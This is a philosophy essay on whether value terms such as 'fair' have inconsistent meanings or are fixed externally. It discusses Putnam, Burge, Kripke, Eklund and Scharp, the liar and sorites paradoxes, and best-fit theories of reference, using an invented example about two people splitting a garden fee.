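# Inconsistency theories of meaning and externalist deference for value terms

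## What could settle what a word such as "fair" means?

Inconsistency theories of meaning hold that the meaning of some words inclines people who understand them to accept principles that cannot all be true. The standard example is "true", because of the liar paradox. The sentence "This sentence is untrue" seems to be untrue if it is true, and true if it is untrue. Some philosophers apply the same view to value terms such as "good", "wrong", "just" and "fair", which people use to evaluate things or guide action.

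Semantic externalists hold that a word's meaning depends partly on things outside the individual speaker, such as how other people use the word, its history, or the physical world. If that is true of value terms, two people could mean the same thing by "fair" without sharing a single principle about fairness. A clash between popular principles might then show only that some of people's opinions about fairness are wrong. The dispute matters to metaethics, which studies what moral words and judgments are about.

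### Semantics and metasemantics

What a word means and what makes it mean that are separate questions, though they are easy to confuse. Jeff Speaks, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010), compares them to two jobs for an anthropologist who studies table manners in a distant community. She can record which acts count as rude there, and she can also ask what about these people gives them those manners rather than others. Speaks also repeats an example from the philosopher David Kaplan. The fact that "ohsnay" means snow in Pig Latin belongs to semantics, while the reason it means snow is a matter of history or sociology and belongs to metasemantics.

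On a simple semantic theory, "fair" refers to a property, fairness, and "the split was fair" is true if the split has that property. Expressivists, among others, don't accept this. They think that value terms serve to express the speaker's attitudes. But they too need a metasemantic theory to explain what gives "fair" that function.

In *Metasemantics and Metaethics*, Laura and François Schroeter divide the metasemantic task in two. Given a value term in a foreign language, "nuba", a theory should explain what makes someone competent with the word, and then how those facts about competence settle what it contributes to a sentence. This is hard because any property we might assign to "nuba" has countless near neighbors that apply to almost the same things. Value terms add another difficulty. If two people disagreed deeply for years about which objects are chairs, we would conclude that they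 were using "chair" for different things. People disagree at least as deeply about what is right, yet we usually still treat them as disagreeing about one subject.

### Principles that speakers accept

What speakers are ready to accept and infer might settle what a word means. On this account, to understand "brother" is to be ready to infer "x is a brother" from "x is a male sibling", and "x has parents" from "x is a brother". The general theory is called conceptual role semantics. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* distinguishes supporters who think a word's meaning depends on the inferences people make or are disposed to make from those who think it depends on the inferences people ought to make. The relevant dispositions can also link experiences to sentences. For "red", the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the key one might be a disposition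 to accept "that is red" when one has the kind of visual experience that red surfaces normally cause.

In *Moral Functionalism*, Jackson and Pettit apply the idea to ethics. They hold that moral terms get their meanings from their roles in "folk morality", the largely unspoken theory that ordinary people bring to moral questions. An act is right if it has whatever property plays the "right" role in that theory. For "fair", the role includes the inferences people draw, the cases they recognize as fair or unfair, and how judgments of fairness move them to act. Matti Eklund calls the principles that matter most on this sort of view "meaning-constitutive". Roughly, a principle is meaning-constitutive if a disposition to accept it is part of competence with the words in it (Eklund (2008), in *Reply to Beall and Priest*).

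The view that inferences fix meaning is clearly right in part, since someone who happily called women "brothers", and saw nothing odd in it, would not have learned the word. But the inferences people draw also depend on everything else they believe, and no two people believe all the same things. If every inference counted toward meaning, no two people would mean the same by anything. Supporters therefore need to say which few inferences count. That looks manageable for "brother", but it is much less clear which to pick for "right" or "fair", because, as Schroeter and Schroeter point out, two speakers seem able to differ on almost any principle or example and still be talking about the same thing.

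### Other speakers and the world

Externalists start from this kind of gap between what people accept and what their words stand for. Their most famous case is a thought experiment in Hilary Putnam's *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975). On Twin Earth, people speak English and live much as we do, but the liquid in their lakes and rain is not H2O. It tastes like water and quenches thirst, but it has a different chemical formula, abbreviated XYZ. In 1750, when nobody on either planet knew the chemistry, Oscar on Earth and his double on Twin Earth could have had the same thoughts and feelings and accepted the same sentences containing "water". Yet Oscar's word referred to H2O and his double's referred to XYZ. Putnam's explanation is that "water" applies to whatever is the same liquid as most of the stuff that speakers in one's community have been calling "water", and it may take a lot of science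 to find out what that is.

Two of Putnam's other examples involve no science fiction. He says that he cannot tell an elm from a beech, and that his concepts of the two are exactly the same. His word "elm" still refers to elms, because other people can tell the difference. "Gold" works in the same way. A few people can test whether a metal is really gold, and everyone else can use the word and leave the testing to them. Putnam calls this the division of linguistic labor. It plays no direct part in the 1750 story, since no one alive then was an expert on the composition of water. What "water" refers to in that story depends on the liquid itself, while what "elm" and "gold" refer to depends in large part on other speakers.

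The social element is even stronger in *Individualism and the mental* (Burge 1979). Tyler Burge imagines a patient who has many true beliefs about his arthritis and one false one, that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, and he gives up the false belief. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same body and experiences and saying the same words, in a community where doctors and dictionaries also apply "arthritis" to various other rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh. Burge argues that the word does not mean arthritis in that community, and that the man there never had the belief that he has arthritis in his thigh. His thoughts differ between the two cases only because his community uses the word differently.

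In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke makes a similar case about names. A man in the street may know only that Richard Feynman was a physicist or something, and be unable to tell him from Murray Gell-Mann, another physicist. He still refers to Feynman, because Feynman's parents gave him that name and it passed from speaker to speaker until it reached this man. Each new speaker has to intend to use the name for the same person as the speaker before. Someone who likes the sound of "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is not using it to refer to the emperor. A name can still refer to someone when the main thing people believe about that person is false. If a man called Schmidt had really proved the theorem for which Kurt Gödel is famous, people who know nothing else about Gödel would still be talking about Gödel, and saying something false about him. Kripke called this a better picture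 of reference, not a finished theory. A chain of use may well run from "Santa Claus" back to a historical saint, but children who use the name are probably not talking about the saint.

Some philosophers still reject externalism, though Sarah Sawyer's remark, quoted in the New Statesman (2025), that "We're all externalists now" fairly reflects how much Twin Earth changed philosophy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one reply, on which Oscar and his double both use "water" to mean the colorless, odorless liquid in *our* lakes and rivers, and "our" picks out different lakes on the two planets. The same entry notes that Burge's argument is compatible with conceptual role semantics, provided that a word's meaning is fixed by its role in the whole community and not in one person's head.

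A bigger worry is that the famous examples are terms for a liquid, a metal, a tree, a disease and a physicist, not value terms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a standard problem for theories like Kripke's is that they are hard to extend to words with no obvious first naming. "Fair" is such a word, since nobody introduced it by pointing at a sample of fairness and naming it. Putnam himself thought that some words, such as "chair", involve no division of linguistic labor. We can't tell from the famous cases whether "fair" is more like "gold" or more like "chair", and philosophers also disagree about whether deferring to others secures reference even for the words in Putnam's and Burge's examples.

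### Ann, Ben and the hundred pounds

An invented example will make the choice concrete. Suppose that everyone in a certain town uses "fair" in a single sense and accepts two principles about dividing things up:

- F1: A division is fair if the shares are equal.
- F2: A division is not fair if someone who contributed more gets no more.

Ann and Ben clear a neighbor's garden for 100 pounds. Ann works three hours and Ben works one, and they take 50 pounds each. The shares are equal, so by F1 the split is fair. Ann contributed more than Ben and got no more than he did, so by F2 the split is not fair.

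The two principles do not contradict each other on their own. If Ann and Ben had worked two hours each, F2 would not have applied. If they had split the money 75 to 25, in proportion to their hours, F1 would not have applied, since it covers only equal shares. Together, F1 and F2 imply that nobody ever divides something equally after contributing unequally, and Ann and Ben have just done that. A town where everyone always did the same amount of work could follow both principles indefinitely without noticing a problem.

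One explanation of what has gone wrong in the town is that the meaning of "fair" is faulty. On this view, understanding the word requires accepting both F1 and F2, just as understanding "brother" requires accepting that brothers are male, so anyone who learns the word properly becomes inclined toward contradiction. Another explanation is that the meaning is fine but the townspeople have at least one false belief about fairness, because "fair" refers to some property that equal splits like Ann and Ben's either have or lack.

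Given what Ann and Ben did, F1 and F2 cannot both be true. An inconsistency theorist can accept this, because on Eklund's view some meaning-constitutive principles are not true. Inconsistency theorists and externalists disagree about whether a person could drop the untrue principle and still use the word with its old meaning. Burge's patient could, since he stopped believing that arthritis can occur in the thigh and still meant arthritis by "arthritis".

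Conceptual role semantics goes only roughly with the inconsistency diagnosis, and externalism only roughly with the false-belief one. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit start from what ordinary people accept, but they take "fair" to pick out the property that folk morality would single out after ideal reflection on all the relevant facts. That reflection might lead people to reject F1. In *Moral Functionalism and Moral Motivation* they allow that judgments such as "this is fair" may be massively mistaken. Externalists cannot simply apply Burge's arthritis case, because his patient had a doctor who knew better, while everybody in the town accepts both principles. A closer parallel is "water" in 1750, when a whole population could have looked at a glass of XYZ and wrongly called it water. That parallel helps only if something in the world is related to "fair" as H2O is to "water".

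If the townspeople have a false belief, then "was the split fair?" has an answer, even if nobody knows it yet, and it makes sense to keep arguing, test F1 and F2 on other cases, and give up whichever does worse. If the meaning of "fair" is itself inconsistent, more argument of that kind will not remove the inconsistency. It is then doubtful whether "fair" refers to anything, and the town might do better with two new words, one for equal shares and one for shares that match contribution.

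The choice also affects whether Ann and Ben contradict each other if they quarrel. Suppose Ben comes to accept only F1 and Ann only F2, so he calls the split fair and she denies it. Her claim contradicts his only if they mean exactly the same thing by "fair", a point Schroeter and Schroeter make about contradiction in general. If each person's meaning consists in the principles that person accepts, Ann and Ben now mean different things, and both could be right. If other speakers or the world keep the meaning the same for both, at most one of them is right about the 50 pounds.

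## How can the meaning of a word be inconsistent?

The principles F1 and F2 lead to a contradiction only when someone like Ben takes an equal share for less work, but the principles people follow in using "true" lead to one as soon as somebody writes down a certain sentence. Most inconsistency theorists have worked on "true" and on vague words such as "bald", and their idea is easiest to understand from those cases.

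### The liar and the sorites

Two principles cover most of what people do with the word "true". Scharp (2018), in *Replies to Bacon, Eklund, and Greenough on Replacing Truth*, calls them T-In and T-Out:

- T-In: If snow is white, then "snow is white" is true, and so on for every other sentence.
- T-Out: If "snow is white" is true, then snow is white, and so on for every other sentence.

Now let L be the sentence "L is not true". The contradiction takes five steps:

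1. Suppose that L is true.
2. L is the sentence "L is not true", so by T-Out, L is not true.
3. The supposition has led to its own denial, so it is false. L is not true, and this no longer depends on supposing anything.
4. But "L is not true" is L. Since we have just established it, T-In lets us conclude that L is true.
5. So L is true and L is not true.

The argument needs only T-In, T-Out, the sentence L and a little logic, chiefly the rule that a supposition is false if it leads to its own denial. Blaming the word "not" doesn't help much, because Curry's paradox, a relative of the liar, doesn't use it. Hofweber (2010), in *Inferential Role and the Ideal of Deductive Logic*, illustrates Curry's paradox with a sentence that amounts to "If this sentence is true, then Santa exists." Suppose the sentence is true. Then by T-Out, if it is true, Santa exists, so on that supposition Santa exists.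 This shows that if the sentence is true, then Santa exists. But that is the sentence itself, so by T-In it is true, and therefore Santa exists. The same reasoning could prove any other claim, including that Santa doesn't exist.

The sorites paradox concerns vague words. A man with one hair on his head is bald. If a man with some number of hairs is bald, then so is a man with one hair more. Applying this second premise 99,999 times leads to the conclusion that a man with 100,000 hairs is bald. Almost everyone agrees that the second premise is false. Yet, as Eklund observes in *Meaning-Constitutivity* (2007), it also seems to be part of what "bald" means. Vague words appear to be tolerant, meaning that some differences are too small ever to affect whether the word applies. Thirty years can make the difference between being old and not being old, but it seems that one second can't. Since thirty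 years is just under a billion seconds, "old" can't really be tolerant.

### Why blame the meanings?

Inconsistency theorists don't deny that both paradoxes contain a faulty step, but they want to explain why every step still looks right. Someone who adds up a bill wrongly stops believing the total once a friend shows her the mistake. In *Trivial Languages*, Båve (2017) points out that people who have concluded that a Curry argument must be bad, logicians included, still find each step valid. They start to doubt it when they look at the whole argument and see where it leads. He argues that if understanding "true" consisted in following some consistent set of rules, we would expect them to balk at the step that breaks the rules.

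Båve has also tried Curry arguments on people with no training in philosophy. A common answer was that sentences on a piece of paper have nothing to do with stars, which is sensible but doesn't identify a bad step in the argument. This evidence is anecdotal, though it fits the general picture. He adds that someone who saw no reason to doubt an instance of the truth principles, but still didn't accept it, would seem not to understand the word "true".

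Persistent conviction doesn't prove that meaning is the source, since people hold many stubborn beliefs that have nothing to do with words. A further argument comes from attempts to solve the liar paradox. One proposal is that the liar sentence is neither true nor false. That may deal with "This sentence is false", but if L is neither true nor false, then L is not true, and steps 4 and 5 bring the contradiction back. Another proposal is that truth comes in levels, but it then has to deal with "This sentence is not true on any level." Philosophers call these revenge paradoxes, because each new problem can be stated in the vocabulary of the solution. Hofweber allows that nobody has found one for some of the more complicated solutions, but suspects that few people have bothered to learn those solutions well enough to look.

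Scharp explains why revenge is so common. Theorists who give up one of the two principles nearly always keep T-Out. Applied to L, T-Out yields "If L is true, then L is not true." In classical logic that is equivalent to "L is not true", which is L. So if logically equivalent sentences always have the same status, anyone who keeps T-Out must give part of their own theory the same status as the liar sentence, which hardly anybody wants to call simply true.

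In *Inconsistency and Replacement*, Eklund favors an abductive argument from revenge. Every account of what "true" contributes to a sentence seems deeply unsatisfactory, and he thinks the best explanation is that every such account conflicts with at least one meaning-constitutive principle. If so, we should expect even the correct account to seem wrong.

That is a better argument than rejecting other solutions to the liar one by one, which is part of Scharp's strategy. As Eklund points out, someone could agree with Scharp about which principles are true, and so avoid revenge as well as he does, while denying that any principle is constitutive of any concept. Eklund also notes that nothing so far singles out "true" as the source of the contradiction. The contradiction depends on logical words too, so a cautious theorist could say only that our principles for several words are jointly inconsistent.

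Rival explanations of the paradoxes don't attribute them to inconsistent meanings. Hofweber (2007), in *Validity, paradox, and the ideal of deductive logic*, argues that philosophers have the wrong idea of what a valid inference is. On his view, the paradoxical arguments use valid forms of reasoning, but it is still rational to reject their conclusions, as ordinary people do. Incurvati and Schlöder also explain the meaning of "true" by its rules of inference. They block the liar by arguing that these rules preserve commitment but not evidence, while the derivation of the contradiction needs rules that preserve evidence. So one can hold that T-In and T-Out give the meaning of "true" without concluding that its meaning is inconsistent.

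Hofweber objects more directly that even if Eklund's approach explains why we feel drawn to each step, it doesn't explain which step is invalid. Eklund needs an ordinary solution to do that, and revenge threatens his solution like everyone else's. This is right, but it isn't much of an objection to a theory of meaning. Båve says explicitly that in his version he makes no claims about validity or truth, only about what it takes to understand certain words.

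### Accepting the contradiction

One could also accept the conclusion of the liar argument. Dialetheism is the view that some contradictions are true, and Bremer argues in *Why and how to be a Dialetheist* that people can rationally believe and assert such contradictions. A dialetheist can say that T-In and T-Out are true because of what "true" means, and that L is both true and not true.

Inconsistency theorists reject that conclusion by distinguishing two senses in which a principle can be "part of the meaning" of a word. Beall and Priest (2007), assessing Eklund's case against dialetheism, describe his version of the distinction. A principle is analytic if it is true by virtue of its meaning, whereas a meaning-constitutive principle is only one that competence disposes people to accept. Båve notes that if every meaning-constitutive principle were true, the inconsistency theory would lead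 straight to dialetheism. Inconsistency theorists therefore have to say that some of these principles are untrue. Båve thinks this is the main reason philosophers reject the theory, though he knows of no good argument against it.

Eklund thinks the sorites shows most clearly that dialetheism is no substitute for his view. Nobody can sensibly treat the sorites argument as sound, since that would mean accepting that men with full heads of hair are bald. This objection is strongest if the liar and the sorites need the same treatment, as Eklund thinks they do, but a dialetheist might reply that they are different problems.

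In the town example, a dialetheist could say that Ann and Ben's split was both fair and not fair. An inconsistency theorist would say that F1 or F2 is untrue, which leaves open what "fair" refers to.

### What does competence require?

So far the inconsistency theory depends on the loose idea that competence commits people to principles that aren't true. Eklund tries to make this more precise by proposing a schema on which competence with the words in a sentence S requires standing in some broadly mental relation R to S. For the paradoxes, S would be, for example, an instance of T-In or the principle that one more hair never stops a man from being bald. He then asks what R could be.

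Understanding a word with an inconsistent meaning doesn't seem to require believing the principles that make it inconsistent. Requiring the belief is the obvious proposal, because it would explain why the sorites is so gripping. But people who have studied the sorites don't believe that one hair never matters, so they would count as incompetent with the word "bald", and it would be strange if studying vagueness had that effect.

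Belief also seems insufficient for full competence with a word. A speaker might believe that all bachelors are unmarried but see no difference in kind between this and any other fact that happens to be true of all bachelors. Eklund thinks that such a speaker isn't fully competent with "bachelor".

A disposition to believe is more promising. Experts on the sorites may still be disposed to believe the tolerance principle, even if their knowledge of the paradox overrides that disposition. Båve builds his version of the theory on such dispositions. He defines being disposed to accept an inference as accepting its conclusion if one accepts the premises, considers premises and conclusion together, and nothing inhibits one from accepting the conclusion. On this account, which fits the experience of working through the liar, the truth principles incline us toward the contradiction, but our competence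 with "not" and "and", plus a little computation, leads us to reject it.

Eklund's worry is that someone might lose the disposition altogether and still seem competent. Timothy Williamson uses cases like this to argue more generally against the idea that competence requires accepting particular principles. One reply is to distinguish competence from full competence. Putnam uses "elm" with its customary meaning only because he defers to others, so he is competent without being fully competent. Perhaps someone with no inclination to accept T-In is in the same position with "true".

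This harsh-sounding claim needn't apply to many experts. Eklund distinguishes a person's explicit theory of a word from what actually guides her use of it. A logician may argue in a book that some instances of T-In fail and still use "true" exactly as her neighbors do. If her theory did change how she used the word, it would be less strange to say that she was no longer fully competent with it.

Båve gives a different answer to the same worry, which Scharp had also raised. Someone who has lost every disposition to use a word may still know exactly what using it would involve. Båve suggests we might say that she "understands" the word in that sense, but not in the proper sense. The distinction is real, though it makes the dispute look partly verbal.

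Competence might instead involve something other than belief, and two candidates are prominent in Douglas Patterson's work on the liar paradox. The first, from linguistics, is having a semantic theory for the language stored in one's language faculty, the part of the mind that handles language. Speakers could have such a theory without believing it, and it could contain untruths. But Eklund imagines Martians who speak our language using very different mental processes. If that is possible, competence doesn't require storing that particular theory.

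The other candidate is a quasi-perceptual impression that the principles are true. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal even to someone who has measured them. T-In might be like that, since it still seems true to people who no longer believe it. This is close to what it is like to study the liar. Eklund's counterexample is a man who applies "white" and "black" to the same things as everyone else, but with the feelings swapped. When he calls a white kettle "white", it feels to him as though he is calling it black. He still seems to use the words with their usual meanings, and he could do so without deferring to anybody.

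In both cases one could weaken the claim and say only that a stored theory, or an impression, is enough for competence, not that it is required. Eklund sees that this would give up too much, because if there are other ways of being competent with "true", competence alone doesn't force anyone into paradox.

His own answer is that competent speakers must treat the constitutive principles in the right way, which he compares to obeying commands. Suppose I decide to obey all your commands, but your instructions are subtly inconsistent. When I notice, I might hesitate, or do whatever seems closest to what you wanted. I would still be trying to obey you, whereas someone who ignored the instructions would not. Similarly, a speaker who knows about the liar paradox can still be aiming to follow the rules for "true", even when she rejects one of them in a particular case. A thoughtful townsperson who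 hears about Ann and Ben, feels pulled both ways, and looks for the verdict that departs least from F1 and F2 would be doing something similar with "fair".

Eklund admits that he has no simple statement of what "the right way" is. This is a real weakness, because without one it is hard to tell a speaker who still follows an inconsistent rule from one who has dropped it. He replies that defenders of conceptual role semantics have the same trouble saying how competent speakers must relate to the inferences that fix meaning, so on this point his view is defensible if theirs is. This reply will reassure people who already like conceptual role semantics, but an externalist may take it as a reason to reject both views.

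### Scharp's "rable" and the idea of entitlement

Scharp (2010), in *Replacing Truth*, calls the paradoxes symptoms of a defect in the concept of truth. He thinks the defect rarely matters, so he doesn't want people to stop saying "true", but he would replace the concept for some theoretical purposes. He illustrates a defective concept with an invented word, "rable", which has two constitutive principles: it applies to anything that is a table, and it doesn't apply to anything red.

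A person could use "rable" for years without trouble if they never came across a red table. According to Ripley's (2014) review of *Replacing Truth*, Scharp defines a concept as inconsistent if its constitutive principles, taken together, have some false consequences. Since there are red tables, "rable" is inconsistent under this definition. Eklund finds it a little jarring to call a concept inconsistent because of a fact about furniture, but he regards this as a matter of terminology. The wide definition is useful here because F1 and F2, like the principles for "rable", conflict only given certain facts.

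Scharp originally disagreed with Eklund about what connects a person to the principles. Eklund reports that Scharp argued that every account in terms of belief or dispositions to believe has counterexamples. Scharp proposed instead that to have a concept is to be defeasibly entitled to believe its constitutive principles, meaning that evidence against them can cancel the entitlement. So someone who rejects T-In because of the liar can still have the concept of truth, since she would have been entitled to believe T-In without that evidence.

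This account handles the expert better than one based on belief, but Eklund asks where the entitlement comes from. He also notes that Scharp's examples are about what people actually accept. If people become entitled by accepting enough principles, it isn't clear why the account can't be psychological after all. Scharp replies that he is happy to stay neutral on the source of the entitlement, though he is tempted by the idea that we are entitled to such principles because we treat each other as entitled to them.

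### Listening for the question "what do you mean?"

Scharp has since changed the theory more radically. He now thinks it was a mistake to define constitutive principles by what competence requires, and instead defines them by how people react in conversation. Occasionally a speaker says something so odd that a listener wonders whether the two of them mean the same thing by some word, which Scharp calls "meaning reflection". Roughly, a principle is constitutive of a word if denying it causes meaning reflection in hearers.

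Pinder (2019) gives an example in *Scharp on inconsistent concepts and their engineered replacements*. Suppose he tells you that French red wines tend to be hoppy. If you wonder what he means by "hoppy", then "French red wines don't tend to be hoppy" is constitutive of "hoppy" for you. If another listener wonders what he means by "wine", the same sentence is constitutive of "wine" for her. Somebody who knows nothing about drinks might not wonder at all, in which case the sentence isn't constitutive of anything for that person.

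So on this test, constitutivity is relative to a word and a person, and it comes in degrees. Scharp suggests that if someone living in the Amazon jungle says there is a penguin outside, you might ask what he means by "penguin", but he could soon convince you that he means what you do. Someone who asserts a flat contradiction would find it much harder to convince you. Scharp measures the degree by how much extra work a speaker must do before other people accept that she has made the claim she seems to be making. Someone willing to do this work can deny any principle, even "all vixens are vixens". A principle counts as constitutive if its degree is above a threshold, but as Pinder points out, Scharp hasn't said where the threshold is.

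Scharp's evidence that T-In and T-Out are constitutive of truth comes from applying this test to "true". If a colleague told you that a sentence was true and then asserted its negation, you would probably wonder whether you had heard her properly, and then what she meant by "true". Scharp still holds that people are entitled by default to constitutive principles, but this now follows from his theory instead of being its starting point. The concept of truth is defective because someone can derive a contradiction from principles that nobody would ask her to defend.

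Scharp says that two words express the same concept only if they have exactly the same constitutive principles. But constitutive principles are relative to speakers, and people differ a little in what makes them stop and ask, so there may be no single concept of truth that everybody shares. Pinder therefore reads the claim that truth is inconsistent as a generalization about typical speakers. Scharp isn't worried by the variation. He compares the concepts of a community to a flock of birds, in which each bird keeps adjusting its course to stay near the rest, and he notes that dictionaries help because people give them weight when arguing about what a word means. He also distinguishes concepts from meanings, in the sense of what a semantic theory assigns to words, so two people with slightly different concepts of fairness needn't be talking past each other.

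The test gives less clear results for "fair" than for "true". In the imaginary town, where everyone accepts F1, a newcomer who called some equal divisions unfair might well be asked what she meant. Elsewhere people often disagree about fairness, and they usually treat this as disagreement about one subject, as Schroeter and Schroeter observed about moral terms generally. On this test, a principle isn't constitutive if people can deny it without anyone asking what they mean. Using the test to show that an actual value term is inconsistent therefore requires principles whose denial sounds like a misuse of the word, not just a moral view that the hearer rejects.

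### Is it only obviousness?

Eklund doubts that the test detects anything special about meaning. "There are trees" is hardly part of what "tree" means, but if someone rejected it, he would wonder whether she meant tree by "tree". If she also rejected many other obvious truths about trees, he would be inclined to conclude that she didn't. The explanation could just be charity, the practice of interpreting people so that they don't come out believing lots of obvious falsehoods. Eklund is adapting a question from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who asked what we explain by calling a sentence analytic that we couldn't explain by calling it obvious.

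Scharp replies that constitutive principles and obvious ones are different. Evolution may be obvious to a biologist, but when an evangelical Christian denies it, the biologist doesn't wonder what the Christian means by "human" or "dog". Conversely, Scharp thinks it isn't at all obvious that the Earth is roughly a sphere, yet people do wonder what members of the Flat Earth Society mean by "Earth". He adds that it would be odd to call something obvious and false, whereas constitutive principles can be false. He also complains that nobody has said clearly what charity predicts in a given case, while his own theory makes testable predictions.

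The biologist is a good example and shows that obviousness alone doesn't trigger questions about meaning. But I don't think it refutes charity. The biologist can already explain what the Christian says by his religion, and so has no need to suspect a difference in meaning. Eklund describes a similar case, in which a woman denies that there are trees. If she explained that big corporations had replaced them all with replicas, he would think her unreliable but no longer think she was misusing the word. In both cases hearers seem to ask about meaning when they can't otherwise make sense of what someone believes.

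Pinder objects that the test can miss principles as well as pick up too many. When someone contradicts a rule that everyone in a discussion has explicitly agreed to follow, the others may assume that she has forgotten the rule or made a logical mistake, and correct her without asking what she means. Yet the rule might still be guiding how all of them use the word.

Scharp could accept that "there are trees" is constitutive of "tree" to a low degree. Eklund anticipates this response and thinks it makes the theory less interesting, since Quine already held that some beliefs are close to the core of what we believe and others near the edge, and it is unsurprising that core beliefs can conflict. Scharp answers that his notion is much richer than Quine's entrenchment because it concerns how conversations go, not just how firmly people hold a belief.

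Even if that is so, it doesn't settle what follows for value terms, because the test may show only that people in the town find it very hard to imagine anyone sincerely denying F1 or F2. An externalist can agree with that and still hold that at least one of these firm beliefs about fairness is false. To rule this out, an inconsistency theorist has to show that a person who gave up F1 for good would no longer be using "fair" with full competence, or would have changed what it means.

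## Does a word with inconsistent principles still refer to anything?

Suppose that F1 and F2 are constitutive of "fair" in the town where Ann and Ben live. They can't both be true there, and inconsistency theorists disagree about whether it follows that "fair" refers to nothing. In *Replacing Truth?* (2014), Eklund distinguishes radical theorists, such as Jody Azzouni and Douglas Patterson, from moderate ones, such as Scharp and himself. A radical might say that "true" has no reference, that it applies to nothing, or even that every sentence is true. Moderates think that a word can have inconsistent principles and still refer to something fairly ordinary.

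Peter Unger argued from principles like the one behind the sorites paradox that there are no heaps, clouds or people. Eklund, in *Incoherentism and the Sorites Paradox*, replies that Unger may be right about which principles govern these words, but that he overlooked the possibility that "heap" refers to something that doesn't make the word's principles true.

### Imperfect claimants

Eklund proposes the best-fit rule, on which a word refers to whatever comes closest to making its constitutive principles true, taken together. Some principles matter more than others, so the referent need not satisfy the largest number of them. If no candidate comes close enough, the word may refer to nothing. He compares speakers to someone working in a paint shop whose boss wants red paint in one corner, yellow paint in another, and any two jars of very similar color in the same corner. If the shop stocks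 enough shades of orange, nobody can follow all these instructions, but an employee who sorted no jars wouldn't be following them any better.

The rule comes from David Lewis's account of theoretical terms. In the simplest case, a word like "electron" refers to whatever makes the theory that introduced it true. But most theories are wrong about something, and it would be strange to say that physicists were talking about nothing until they had every detail right. So Lewis let the word refer to whatever comes closest to fitting the theory. Eklund adds that the same applies when a theory is inconsistent rather than merely false.

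Lewis applied the same thought to the word "value" in *Dispositional theories of value*, where he proposes that, roughly, something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. J. L. Mackie had defended an error theory, on which ordinary moral judgments are false because nothing has the kind of value they attribute to things. Lewis grants that Mackie is right, strictly speaking, because anything that perfectly deserved the name "value" would have to meet an impossible condition. Loosely speaking, though, we can give the name to something that deserves it imperfectly. Lewis preferred to say calmly that values are not quite what some people took them to be, but he thought the choice between saying this and announcing that there are no values was mostly a matter of temperament.

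Smith (1989), writing in the same symposium, faced a similar choice about "right". If reason doesn't supply the principles his analysis of rightness requires, every judgment that an act is right is strictly speaking false. He thought we could still avoid Mackie's conclusion by deciding that "rightness isn't everything we thought it was".

Lewis's remark about temperament is awkward for anyone who hopes best fit will settle whether a word refers. Best fit can rank the candidate referents, but if it is up to us how good a candidate has to be, Mackie and Lewis could agree on the whole ranking and still disagree about whether there are values.

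### Scoring the candidates for "fair"

To see how the ranking might work, suppose that the townspeople accept one more principle:

- F3: Whether a division is fair does not depend on who has more power.

We can give F1 a weight of 3, F2 a weight of 2 and F3 a weight of 1. "Fair" might refer to equal division or to division in proportion to contribution. If it refers to equal division, F1 is true, but F2 is false because Ann and Ben split the money equally although Ann contributed more. If it refers to proportional division, F2 is true, but F1 is false because their equal split wasn't proportional. F3 is true either way.

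| What "fair" might refer to | F1 | F2 | F3 | Score with weights 3, 2, 1 | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | true | false | true | 4 | 2 |
| Proportional division | false | true | true | 3 | 2 |

With the weights 3, 2 and 1, "fair" refers to equal division. So the 50–50 split was fair, and F2 is false even though everyone in the town accepts it. In Eklund's terminology, "fair" misfires, which means roughly that it doesn't refer to exactly what its users intend.

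With equal weights the two candidates tie, and it is indeterminate which of them "fair" refers to. Eklund expects this to happen often, since there is no reason why exactly one candidate should come closest. He mentions Hartry Field's example of "mass" in Newtonian physics. Nothing fits everything Newtonian physicists believed about mass, but relativistic mass and rest mass both seem to come closest, so Field thought the Newtonians' word was indeterminate between them.

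A tie between two acceptable interpretations of "fair" leaves unsettled only the cases where they differ. Ann and Ben's split is fair on one interpretation and not on the other, so nothing settles whether it was fair. But if they had each worked two hours, then on both interpretations an equal split would have been fair and giving Ben 90 pounds would have been unfair.

The table leaves out other candidates, so it is less decisive than it looks. F1 requires only that equal shares be enough for fairness, so a property that every division has would also make F1 true. That property would satisfy F3 too, so it would score 4, the same as equal division. To rule it out, we need either further principles, such as that some divisions are unfair, or a reason independent of the principles to prefer some candidates. Lewis suggested one such reason, that some properties are by nature more eligible to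 be meant than others. Eklund allows that this "reference magnetism", if it is real, could leave a word with a single best candidate. It is an attractive way to exclude gerrymandered candidates, but it's hard to see why equal division should be more eligible than proportional division, or the reverse.

### Why not say that the word is empty?

Eklund's main argument against the radicals is that their conclusion is less credible than anything they could use to support it. He calls it a Moorean fact that some sentences are true. The term comes from G. E. Moore, who held that some common-sense beliefs are more certain than any philosophical argument against them. If an inconsistency theory seems to imply that nothing is true, Eklund would reject a step in the reasoning.

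Patterson concludes that sentences of natural languages have no truth conditions, including ordinary ones like "snow is white" as well as the liar sentence. He thinks that people understand a language because their minds store a theory of its truth conditions, and that the liar paradox shows this theory to be inconsistent. An untrue theory can still explain how people talk, just as false beliefs can explain how people act, but we can't use it to determine what truth conditions sentences really have. Pinder's *Borg's Minimalism and the Problem of Paradox* raises a related difficulty for Emma Borg, who thinks that sentences do have truth conditions. Part of the appeal of her view is that it fits well with the idea of a stored semantic theory, and Pinder argues that the liar paradox seriously threatens that fit.

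Patterson's view has the advantage of not requiring him to work out the truth conditions of an inconsistent language, but Eklund doubts that he can avoid that work. Someone who goes through the liar argument and concludes that snow is both white and not white has clearly done something wrong, so Patterson still needs to distinguish sentences that people can correctly assert from those they can't. Drawing that distinction is about as hard as finding truth conditions, and someone who has drawn it has arguably found them. Eklund admits that the dispute may then be little more than a matter of terminology.

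He also objects that the paradoxes seem to arise for thoughts as well as sentences. If they show that sentences have no meaning, they should also show that thoughts have no content, but Patterson's own account of language relies on thoughts having content.

Alexis Burgess and John Burgess, whose view Eklund groups with his own, Patterson's and Scharp's, combine an inconsistency theory of "true" with fictionalism. Fictionalists think we can usefully talk as if certain things were so without believing that they are, much as people say that Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street. A fictionalist about "fair" could let the townspeople carry on judging divisions even though nothing is really fair. But a story in which F1 and F2 both hold becomes inconsistent once Ann and Ben have split the money. The townspeople would still have to decide what to say about that split, and they might well look for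 whatever fits their principles best.

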